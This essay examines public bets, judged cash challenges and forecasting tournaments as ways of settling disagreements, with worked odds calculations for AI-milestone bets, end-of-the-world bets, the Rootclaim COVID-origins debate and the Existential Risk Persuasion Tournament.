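*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) records the terms of an unusually large bet of this kind, made in August 2026. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year at some point before 2034. Benjamin Moll, an economist, and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not.

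Let S be the amount a bettor could lose, W the amount he could win, and p the probability he gives to winning. If he cares only about the money, the bet is worth taking when

pW − (1 − p)S > 0, or p > S / (S + W).

MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll's side profits on average if the chance is lower. Accepting the bet shows whether a person puts the chance above or below 20%, but not how far above or below. Ho would take the same side whether he put the chance at 19% or at 0.1%, although a stake of $200,000 suggests that his estimate isn't close to 20%.

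The bettors tried to prevent arguments about the result. They will use an official government series and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a deep recession won't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. A neutral arbiter will settle any remaining dispute, but the bettors have not yet chosen one.

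### Bets on what AI can do

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

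Turing left many details open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A Wager on the Turing Test*. Each side has one seat on a committee, and those two members choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human participants. Each judge chats for two hours with each of the three people and with the computer. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the three people.

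After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan doubted that AI would soon do much better. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him $500 that it would. Barnett wins if an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett paid his stake in January 2023. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one.

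Three months later a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, a newer model. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, an A, and reported this with "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 then got the highest score in the class on an exam for a course he had never taught before (Caplan, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett only had to name a test that Caplan accepted as fair, and the evidence that changed Caplan's mind arrived almost six years before the bet formally ends in 2029.

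Caplan also judges a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if at least one of several dramatic changes is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan" (Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). Karnofsky is trusting Caplan's reputation, and outsiders can't check the verdict as easily as they can check a misprint in one of Knuth's books.

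In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel both men accept. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will pay $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he loses, and Brundage will pay $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses.

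Brundage therefore needs a chance of winning above 91% to break even. Marcus could take the bet while believing that Brundage's chance is anything below 91%, and the two added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage likes Marcus's choice, losing the bet would matter less to him than simply losing $20,000.

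AI 2027 also invited bets, alongside its cash offers for errors and alternative scenarios. Its authors bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that AI will reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. Their other confirmed bet, with Jan Kulveit, compares AI 2027 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's older set of predictions. According to the AI Futures Project, Kulveit will pay the project $800 if the new scenario proves at least as accurate as the old one by April 2028, and will receive $100 if it does not. The judges will come from a list of three named people and the top three AI systems at the time.

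On those terms the project breaks even if it has an 11% chance of winning. Yet the announcement includes a joke that 8:1 odds amount to giving money away to Kulveit. That makes sense if its writer put the project's chance below 11%. The complaint would be more natural if the project were risking the $800, because it would then need an 89% chance to break even. The announcement also gives no method for comparing the accuracy of two long stories about different years.

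### How the result could be disputed

Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries, each with little or no human involvement. Even if AI does the other seven, he needs at least one of these. The panel would then have to decide whether, for instance, an AI's screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, and film critics disagree about that kind of question every year.

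The coding task looks more objective, but its result could depend on how the judges read "bug-free." An AI must "reliably construct bug-free code" of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language. Few human-written programs of that length are free of bugs, and AI tools have become very good at finding the remaining ones, as they did in curl. If the judges take "bug-free" literally, better AI could make the task harder to pass, because it would find more faults in the code. Brundage could argue that the code only needs to be as reliable as a good programmer's, but the bet doesn't include that standard.

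A task can count even if nobody has attempted it with AI. The judges decide whether AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This protects Brundage if no company builds a system for writing obituaries. But the judges may have to estimate what an untried system could do, and the bet was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

Marcus and Brundage have clarified two tasks. They specified that biographies should match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries. After a mathematician objected to a task that required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs into a form that a computer can check, they limited it to 20 papers that rely on results already in that form. The AI must succeed on all 20, so an AI with an independent 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only 36% of the time.

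The Turing test bet faces a different problem, because many people may believe that AI has already won it. Rao reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* (June 2026) that two language models had convinced people they were human. That result does not decide the bet, which requires the committee's own session and two-hour interviews. In 2014 Kurzweil rejected a claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, though a pass would have helped him. He expected a long run of dubious claims (*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014)).

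Even an official session could end in a dispute, because the rules call for at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A computer that was indistinguishable from a person could still fail a trial, because it has to rank as high as two of the three people. If it had an even chance in each of three independent trials, it would pass at least one 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. By late 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question opened by Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, had put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%, presumably assuming that the committee will settle how many trials the computer must pass.

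Passing the Turing test might also no longer settle Kapor and Kurzweil's disagreement. They chose it as a measure of human-level intelligence, but researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

### Betting on economic statistics

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will soon transform much, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the economy would stay roughly normal for three years (Precariat Musings, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*). DeBoer preferred economic measures because they are "more-or-less objective" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). Alexander does not seem to have accepted the bet.

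DeBoer wins only if every condition on a long list holds in February 2029. *zeshen's Shortform* reproduces many of them. Unemployment must be at most 18%, total output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category in the official jobs figures may have lost half its jobs. zeshen agreed with deBoer about everything except the condition on occupational categories, because some categories are very small.

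The wording of that condition greatly affects the odds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides jobs into about 20 broad groups and about 800 detailed occupations. If each category independently had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be 2% for the groups and 55% for the occupations. DeBoer could be right about AI and still lose the bet because one very small occupation shrank.

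His other limits would allow a serious upheaval. He would still meet the unemployment condition if the rate rose to 17%, far above its peak of 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. Vasco Grilo and David Manheim, a professional forecaster, chose a lower threshold for their bet in May 2025. Manheim wins $2,000 for a charity if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027 and otherwise donates $1,000 (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*). He needs only a 33% chance of winning to break even, and the bet will be settled sooner. But neither bet can show that AI caused a rise in unemployment.

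People may also bet for reasons other than their beliefs. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, an AI critic called Remmelt stakes $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, partly as a hedge, because he wants money to organise people against AI companies if they become weaker. He would break even on average if the chance of a crash were 17%. He later lowered his estimate to about one in eight, so he now expects to lose money on average, but he intends to honour the bet.

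### Finding an opponent and tying up money

A bet needs the other side's agreement, whereas a critic can send Knuth a correction without his. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet about artificial general intelligence, and supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) wrote that Musk did not reply. Marcus later challenged Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise that stake to $10 million (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Silence is weak evidence that Musk doubts his own forecast, because he is very rich and busy.

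People who have publicly registered a prediction can also be hard to hold to a bet. The writer Gwern looked through the predictions on Long Bets, the site that hosts Kapor and Kurzweil's wager, for ones he could profitably bet against. He expected most of the predictors to back out, delay or quibble over technicalities (*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*).

Long bets also tie up money. Barnett paid Caplan $500 six years before the deadline. If Barnett wins, he presumably gets it back with another $500, so ignoring interest, he needs a 50% chance of winning to break even. But at 5% a year, $500 would have grown to $670 by 2029, and he needs a 67% chance of winning $1,000 to match that. Moll's group avoided this cost by leaving the money with the bettors. The winners must therefore trust the losers to pay. Ho could owe $200,000 years from now, and only concern for his reputation would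 make him pay it.

Most stakes are too small to pay for research. If Basch is 80% sure of winning, his expected profit is $60, which wouldn't cover a careful reading of AI 2027's technical supplements. Ho's expected profit is $37,500 if he puts the chance of explosive growth at 5%. That could pay for months of work, but further research would help him financially only if it might make him change his bet. He also has no need to publish what he learns, since he collects the same amount either way.

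### What one result can show

Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a milestone a 60% chance while the other gives it 40%. If the milestone is reached, the observer should be 60% confident in the first forecaster and 40% in the second, so one result barely separates them. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is more informative because its odds are extreme. A Brundage loss would count heavily against anyone who had been more than 91% sure that AI would complete eight tasks, but it would not show which of their many reasons was wrong.

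In an earlier bet, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that at most one of several AI milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. They lost because more than one did. The milestones included a score above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market page, lists the terms.

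Barnett conceded well before the deadline. In a comment copied on the same market's page, he said that his AI timelines had been too long and that he had chosen the milestones carelessly. Extending past trends would have shown that he would lose unless progress slowed greatly. Someone who saw only the result could not tell how much each mistake contributed to the loss.

More bets don't necessarily give better evidence of forecasting skill. The AI Futures Project complained that most of the offers it received depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve their successors) in 2027 or 2028. The chance of winning ten independent even bets by luck is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same explosion, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single bet.

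### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win. When Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017, Caplan, the optimist, therefore paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Under their terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

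Let p now be the probability that AI ends the world before the deadline. Yudkowsky receives $100 and expects to repay 200(1 − p) dollars, so without interest both sides break even at 50%. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030. If both men value a dollar today as much as (1 + r)ⁿ dollars that they are sure to receive in n years, the break-even probability is

p = 1 − (1 + r)ⁿ / 2.

Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 in 2030, again adjusted for inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) calls these terms much better for him because his money will double in under four years. The table lists the first bet as lasting 13 years and the second as four.

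| Yearly interest above inflation | Break-even chance of doom, Yudkowsky | Break-even chance of doom, Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | None: he gains at any probability | 27% |

The formula compares the bet with not betting, but a pessimist may be able to borrow the money elsewhere, and a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. Yudkowsky is in effect paying 5.5% a year above inflation, so if a bank would have lent to him for less, he would have done better to borrow there, however certain he was of doom. His acceptance may therefore reflect his other borrowing options as much as his beliefs. Colbourn's acceptance is more striking because his terms cost at least 19% a year above inflation.

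Caplan thinks pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years. It has less force against someone who puts the chance at 20%, because they will probably have to repay the debt.

Lenders also want security. Colbourn made another bet, for €10,000, that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027 (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). In the comments, someone who seems to be Colbourn says he can borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year. Another commenter points out that if he has to put up collateral worth twice what he receives, he would do better to donate his own money now to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

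If the pessimist offers no guarantee, the optimist has to trust them to repay money that they have every reason to spend and little reason to save. This limits such bets to sums the pessimist could easily repay, and a $100 bet is too small to show much about the pessimist's belief that the world will end.

### Conditional bets and earlier milestones

The AI Futures Project asked for conditional bets so that wagers would not all depend on the same event. In a conditional bet, both sides get their money back unless a specified event happens. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance to an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that the US government would take over the leading AI company if there were one. Another person gives 40% and 20%. Both put the chance of an explosion followed by a takeover at 8%, so they have nothing to bet on if the bet covers the combined outcome,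 although they disagree strongly about each part. A bet on the takeover that counts only if there is an explosion lets them test their disagreement about the takeover.

The bettors will probably learn nothing. By their own figures, the bet has a 60% to 90% chance of being cancelled, and they could still argue about whether an explosion had occurred.

Carlsmith's premises for AI risk are already conditional in this way. If power-seeking AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, Aschenbrenner thought there was a 20% chance that humanity would permanently lose power, and Lifland thought there was an 80% chance. They could make an even-odds bet on this that takes effect only if the damage occurs. But Lifland probably couldn't collect if humanity lost power, so Aschenbrenner would have to pay him as soon as the bet took effect.

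Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, assigned probabilities to several dozen claims, many with detailed rules for deciding them. They gave a 60% chance that AI would beat most trained people at forecasting world events by the end of November 2026. They gave an 85% chance that AI would produce a number theory paper good enough for a top journal by the end of 2029, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge and computing costs limited to $100,000. Their last claim is that historians in 2060 will agree that humanity had faced more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. Someone who doubts that claim can start comparing the pair's forecasts with results decades before 2060.

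A milestone is useful only if the two sides expect different things. If a believer in rapid progress gives it a 90% chance and a sceptic gives it 85%, its arrival is only 1.06 times as likely on the believer's view, and both will say they expected it. If the sceptic gives it 30%, its arrival is three times as likely on the believer's view. Finding such a milestone is hard when people agree about test scores but not about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how closely benchmarks (standard tests of AI) track progress towards AI that can do every human job.

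### Scored forecasts for 2025

Forecasters can be scored without finding an opponent or betting money. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

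| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
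| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks and too low on two others. It was much too low on revenue, even though the forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone else. This was partly because the starting revenue figure was months out of date. But Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have raised forecasts to about $19 billion at most, which would still have been too low. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold.

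Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for AI acting on its own, and all three ratings rose. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. These three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The low forecast for weapons outweighed the two forecasts on the right side of 50%, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

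The survey also compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 with those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but after a year and eleven questions the difference was not statistically significant, even though the groups had very different views of the future. An even bet between one member of each group would have told us less than the survey did.

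Forecasters can revise their predictions as they learn more, but they have to keep to the terms of any bet they have made. By December 2025, Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, three years too late for the AI Futures Project to win the $100 bet it had made with Basch on an earlier forecast.

Betting money gives people a reason to be careful. Several respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score the test allows, apparently without having noticed the limit. Another described a forecast as a naive guess. None of them lost money by this, but a bettor who overlooked the limit would have lost money to an opponent who had read the rules.

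## Cash challenges decided by judges

Bettors on AI milestones can wait to see what happens, but some disputes are about the past. Covid-19 may have passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory, and only decisive new evidence would show which. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, was willing to bet $100,000 on the answer and let two judges decide who had won.

Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that calculates the probability of disputed claims. It starts from background statistics and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Before the debate it put the chance of a laboratory leak at 89%, according to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*.

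His model was James Randi, who offered $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate paranormal powers in a laboratory. Randi could let people try without risking their own money, because anyone without powers would fail the test. Rootclaim has no such test, and it admits that judges can err, so challengers have to stake as much as it does. If judges wrongly sided with a challenger one time in ten, free entry would be worth $10,000 on average to someone with no case.

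### Two judges and fifteen hours of argument

Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, took up the offer after Wilf mentioned it in a comment thread on Scott Alexander's blog. Alexander held the stakes for a $1,000 fee and later described the contest in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. $100,000 was a large part of what Miller owned.

Miller and Wilf advertised for judges on a forum for the blog's readers and agreed on two. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on mathematical virology. The debaters paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

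Each judge could choose natural origin, laboratory leak or undecided. A debater won the other's $100,000 only if both judges chose his side, as *Did CoViD-19 come from a lab?* explains. Miller guessed that a smart and unbiased judge would side with him 80% of the time. If the two judges decided independently and neither was undecided, that gave him a 64% chance of winning, a 4% chance of losing and a 32% chance of a draw, for an expected profit of $60,000 before costs.

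If the judges were certain to agree, his expected profit would still be $60,000, but his chance of losing would rise from 4% to 20%. The real risk was probably between the two, because both judges would watch the same debate and the same bad argument could mislead both. Adding a second judge therefore reduces the debaters' risk by less than the 4% figure implies.

The debate had three sessions and lasted about 15 hours. The first session covered the early cases in Wuhan. The second covered the virus's genes, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin speaking for Rootclaim. The third covered how to combine the evidence. Each session began with prepared arguments, followed by hours of questions from the judges and the opponent.

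Each side had to explain a coincidence. Miller's was that a pandemic of animal origin started in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, and Wilf and Deigin's was that a virus from the laboratory caused its first known cluster of cases at a market that sold live wild animals. Wilf and Deigin also pointed to the furin cleavage site, a feature that helps the virus infect human cells and that its known close relatives lack. Miller argued that the site would have been a strange choice for an engineer.

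Questioning worked best on narrow factual claims. Wilf cited 92 illnesses that might have been Covid before the market outbreak. Miller answered that a World Health Organization study had followed them up and rejected them all. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later quoted the study, which supports Miller on the 92 cases. But according to the study, antibodies might have faded before the blood tests, so it could not rule out earlier spread. A judge could check Miller's answer by reading the study, but still had to decide how much the answer mattered.

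### The verdict and the probabilities

Both judges chose natural origin, and Miller won the $100,000. Stansifer explained his decision in about 30,000 words and van Treuren in about 10,000, and both included a calculation of the odds. The table gives the results for the judges, the debaters and two people who followed the debate, converted from a list that a reader posted on Astral Codex Ten.

| Person | Odds |
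|---|---|
| Peter Miller, debater | 500 billion billion to 1 for natural origin |
| Eric Stansifer, judge | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |
| Will van Treuren, judge | 300 to 1 for natural origin |
| Daniel Filan, viewer | 25 to 1 for natural origin |
| Scott Alexander, viewer | 16 to 1 for natural origin |
| Saar Wilf, debater | 500 to 1 for a laboratory leak |

Miller's number was a joke. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 during the debate, to show where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error, and Miller replied in kind. Even without Miller's number, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 600,000, although everybody had heard the same arguments.

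The judges had little trust in their own calculations. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate, and added his figures only because it seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren also reasoned through the question without numbers and was relieved to reach the same answer. He thought that such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because the intuition goes into choosing the evidence and the values, where readers are less likely to notice it.

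### Why Wilf rejected the verdict

Wilf paid but did not change his mind. Rootclaim now puts the chance of a laboratory leak at 94%, higher than before the debate, and blames its loss on its own mistakes in setting up the contest.

His main complaint concerns the market. The strength of that evidence is

P(first cluster at the market, if natural) / P(first cluster at the market, if a leak).

Miller argued that only about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a lab leak was very unlikely to show up there first. If a natural outbreak was almost certain to start there, the first cases appearing at the market multiply the odds of natural origin by 10,000. Wilf put the probability that a natural outbreak would start at the market below 3%, because it could have started in many other places. He put the probability that a leak would first show up there at 1% or more, because the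 market was busy and other seafood markets had later had outbreaks of their own. On his figures, the factor is at most 3. Starting from even odds, a factor of 10,000 makes natural origin 99.99% likely, and a factor of 3 makes it 75% likely.

After a long correspondence with Wilf, Alexander cut his own factor from 10,000 to 500. Wilf still thought this was far too high, and claimed that without the market evidence, Alexander's calculation would give a 94% chance of a leak. Alexander replied that many of the later market outbreaks had been traced to imported goods or migrant workers, so they were poor evidence that markets attract outbreaks in general. In *COVID origins debate* (April 2024), Wilf complained that Alexander had not had time to learn the whole method.

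Wilf also thought his own caution had counted against him. He said he could have claimed a one-in-a-million chance that the furin cleavage site evolved naturally, but used a factor of only 20 or 30 to allow for mistakes in his model. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf argued that when the judges could not tell who was right, they ended up roughly averaging the two sides' figures, which favoured the debater with the more extreme ones.

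Judges who average the two debaters' estimates reward exaggeration. Suppose one debater claims a factor of 10,000 for his best evidence, the other claims 20 for hers, and each says the other's evidence is worth nothing (a factor of 1). A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two estimates for each piece of evidence gets 100 for the first debater's and about 4.5 for the second's, so the first wins at odds of 22 to 1. If the second had also claimed 10,000, they would have tied.

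Van Treuren and Stansifer denied that their decisions rested only on the numbers, so this probably explains less of the result than Wilf believes. His complaint is still a good reason to tell judges beforehand how to treat extreme estimates.

Giving the verdict no weight at all is harder to defend. Rootclaim tells potential challengers that someone truly confident should expect far better than a 50% chance of winning before competent judges. If being right makes a debater more likely to win, losing is some evidence of being wrong. Suppose judges reach the correct answer 80% of the time. Wilf started at 89%, so a loss should have lowered his probability to about 34% if the two judges were completely independent, or to about 67% if they always agreed. To end up at 94%, he must have thought that the verdict contained almost no information, or that other evidence outweighed it.

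### Debating skill and the choice of judges

Some of Miller's advantage came from skill. According to Astral Codex Ten, he seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point". A judge can't easily tell whether someone this knowledgeable is right, because years of study make a person more likely to have the correct answer but also better at defending a wrong one.

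Rootclaim's current default rules are meant to make quick thinking less important. The debaters first argue in a shared document, with 48 hours for each turn, and may not bring new material to the live debate without permission. Each turn's word limit is 30% lower than the last, to stop either side from burying the other in text. If the first limit is 10,000 words, a debater can write at most about 33,300 words, however many turns there are. The judges can comment throughout, so debaters can find out what the judges have misunderstood before the vote. Alexander liked the idea of a written debate but did not think it would have changed this result.

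Under one of the new rules, judges should leave checking sources to the opposing side. This saves the judges time. Van Treuren and Stansifer spent many of their hours double-checking what the debaters had told them. But the rule could also make verdicts less reliable, because a false citation stands if the opponent overlooks it.

Finding acceptable judges can be harder than finding an opponent. Wilf had also agreed to debate Steve Kirsch, a wealthy critic of vaccines, but a year later they still had not agreed on judges. Alexander thinks a debate needs a subject on which many intelligent people are undecided. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, the flat-Earth side would reject any judge who already knew it was round, and anyone still undecided would be too odd to trust as a judge.

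Outsiders can't conclude much when nobody accepts a challenge. Rootclaim argues that a public offer with real stakes is strong evidence for its claims, because anyone who knows better can take the money. But Alexander, who disagreed with Rootclaim about vitamin D and Covid, discussed a bet with Wilf and gave up because they couldn't agree on terms. Other people may be right but unable to risk $100,000. Rootclaim says they can pool their money, and it will accept $10,000 from people already involved in the public debate.

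Two judges are too few to show how much the result depended on who they were. Since the sessions are on video, somebody could pay more pairs of judges to watch them and vote separately. At the original fee, five more pairs would cost $50,000. If most of them also chose natural origin, the choice of judges probably wouldn't explain Miller's win, though his debating skill still might.

The judges' published reasons are the best answer to these objections. Readers who distrust the verdict can look for the step where they think the judges went wrong, as Wilf did. Entrants to Open Philanthropy's contest had no such explanation.

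The debate also persuaded some of its audience. Alexander's estimate of the probability of a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. A prediction market on the origin itself moved much less, with the probability of a laboratory leak falling from about 70% to 60%, perhaps because many of its traders never watched the debate.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence. Weissman (2026) claims that coding and logic errors reversed the conclusion of one of the papers Miller had relied on, while the virologist Rasmussen defends natural origin in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*. Coding errors can be checked, so a bounty could pay people for finding any in that paper without anyone having to decide where the virus came from. Miller's payment was final, regardless of what researchers discover later.

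### What the debate cost

The $100,000 moved from Wilf to Miller, so it was not a cost to the two sides together. Deciding who should get it cost $10,000 in judges' fees and $1,000 for holding the stakes. The debaters' time probably cost much more. If each side put in 500 hours worth $50 an hour, their time would be worth $50,000 and the whole exercise would cost $61,000.

If Miller paid half the fees, his expected profit was $54,500. That is $109 an hour if he worked 500 hours, or about $55 an hour if he worked 1,000. His expected profit was far more than titotal's $500 for the AI 2027 critique, but unlike titotal, he could have lost $100,000.

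Judging this careful would be too expensive for most contests. Open Philanthropy received 135 essays on AI. Having two judges spend 100 hours each on every essay, at the same $50 an hour, would have cost $1.35 million, six times the prize money. A funder could afford such judging for two or three finalists.

### When the offeror keeps control

Stefan Lanka, a German biologist who denies that the measles virus exists, kept more control over his offer than Wilf, who gave up control of the result once the judges were in place. In 2011 Lanka promised €100,000 for a scientific publication that proved the virus exists and gave its diameter. David Bardens, a doctor, sent him six papers and sued when Lanka refused to pay.

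In 2015 a court in Ravensburg ordered Lanka to pay after the court's expert concluded that the six papers together proved the virus exists. A higher court in Stuttgart reversed the decision in February 2016, holding that whoever offers a reward sets its terms and that Lanka had asked for a single publication. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let that ruling stand.

Lanka kept his money even though scientists have no serious doubt that a virus causes measles. The Stuttgart court only had to decide what his offer required, and it did not side with him on the cause of measles. If Lanka and Bardens had agreed on judges and asked them whether the virus exists, Bardens would almost certainly have won.

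Courts sometimes side with the claimant. The Institute for Historical Review, a Holocaust denial group, offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust happened. An Auschwitz survivor claimed the money as a witness who had seen his family led to the gas chambers. The group did not accept his claim, so he sued and won, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. A court can make a payer honour an offer, but the claimant has to go through a lawsuit and may still lose because of how the payer worded a condition.

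In *The Moral Landscape*, the writer Sam Harris argued that science can answer questions about right and wrong. In 2013 he invited critics to refute him in at most 1,000 words, and offered $2,000 for the best essay and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. The philosopher Russell Blackford chose the best of more than 400 entries, while Harris himself decided whether he had been persuaded. Blackford chose Ryan Born's essay, which won the $2,000 in 2014. Harris published a reply explaining why he was not convinced, and nobody won the $20,000.

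Harris's smaller prize was credible because he could not deny it to a critic who had embarrassed him. The larger one depended on his own word, like the Future Fund's threshold prizes, but no superforecasters would step in if he refused to pay. He would also have had to retract his position publicly to award it. But readers learned more from two prizes than they would have from one, because they saw both which objection Blackford thought was best and why Harris rejected it.

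### A student debate about AI

In a student debate at the University of Virginia, Varnum Bayless and Christoph Schoer argued that AI will significantly increase biological risk in the next five years, and won $4,000 for the most convincing case after three rounds, according to the university's *The Jefferson Society crowns winners of the first Martin Skeptical Debate*. A prize like this rewards a persuasive argument, whether or not the speakers would bet on it.

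Their claim can be checked at a set date, unlike claims about the origin of Covid. Before a debate, the organisers could define "significantly", for example as a specific rise in the number of people able to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. They could then pay half the prize according to the judges' verdict and the other half five years later to whichever side turns out to be right.

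## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction to argue with each other for four months. Unlike Wilf and Miller's debate, the tournament had no judges to decide who was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that, because experts know their subjects and superforecasters are good at predicting, the two groups should have been able to agree on good estimates with money at stake.

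### Paying for accuracy and for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, who had earned the title by making accurate short-term predictions about things like foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 89 were experts, mostly on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change.

Participants estimated how likely each danger was to cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some of 45 shorter-term questions. They first worked alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged these teams, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described all this in a podcast interview, Rodriguez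 and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

The organisers offered each participant $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Even the lowest payment works out to about $42 an hour for 48 hours of work, which is probably far more than titotal earned for his critique of AI 2027.

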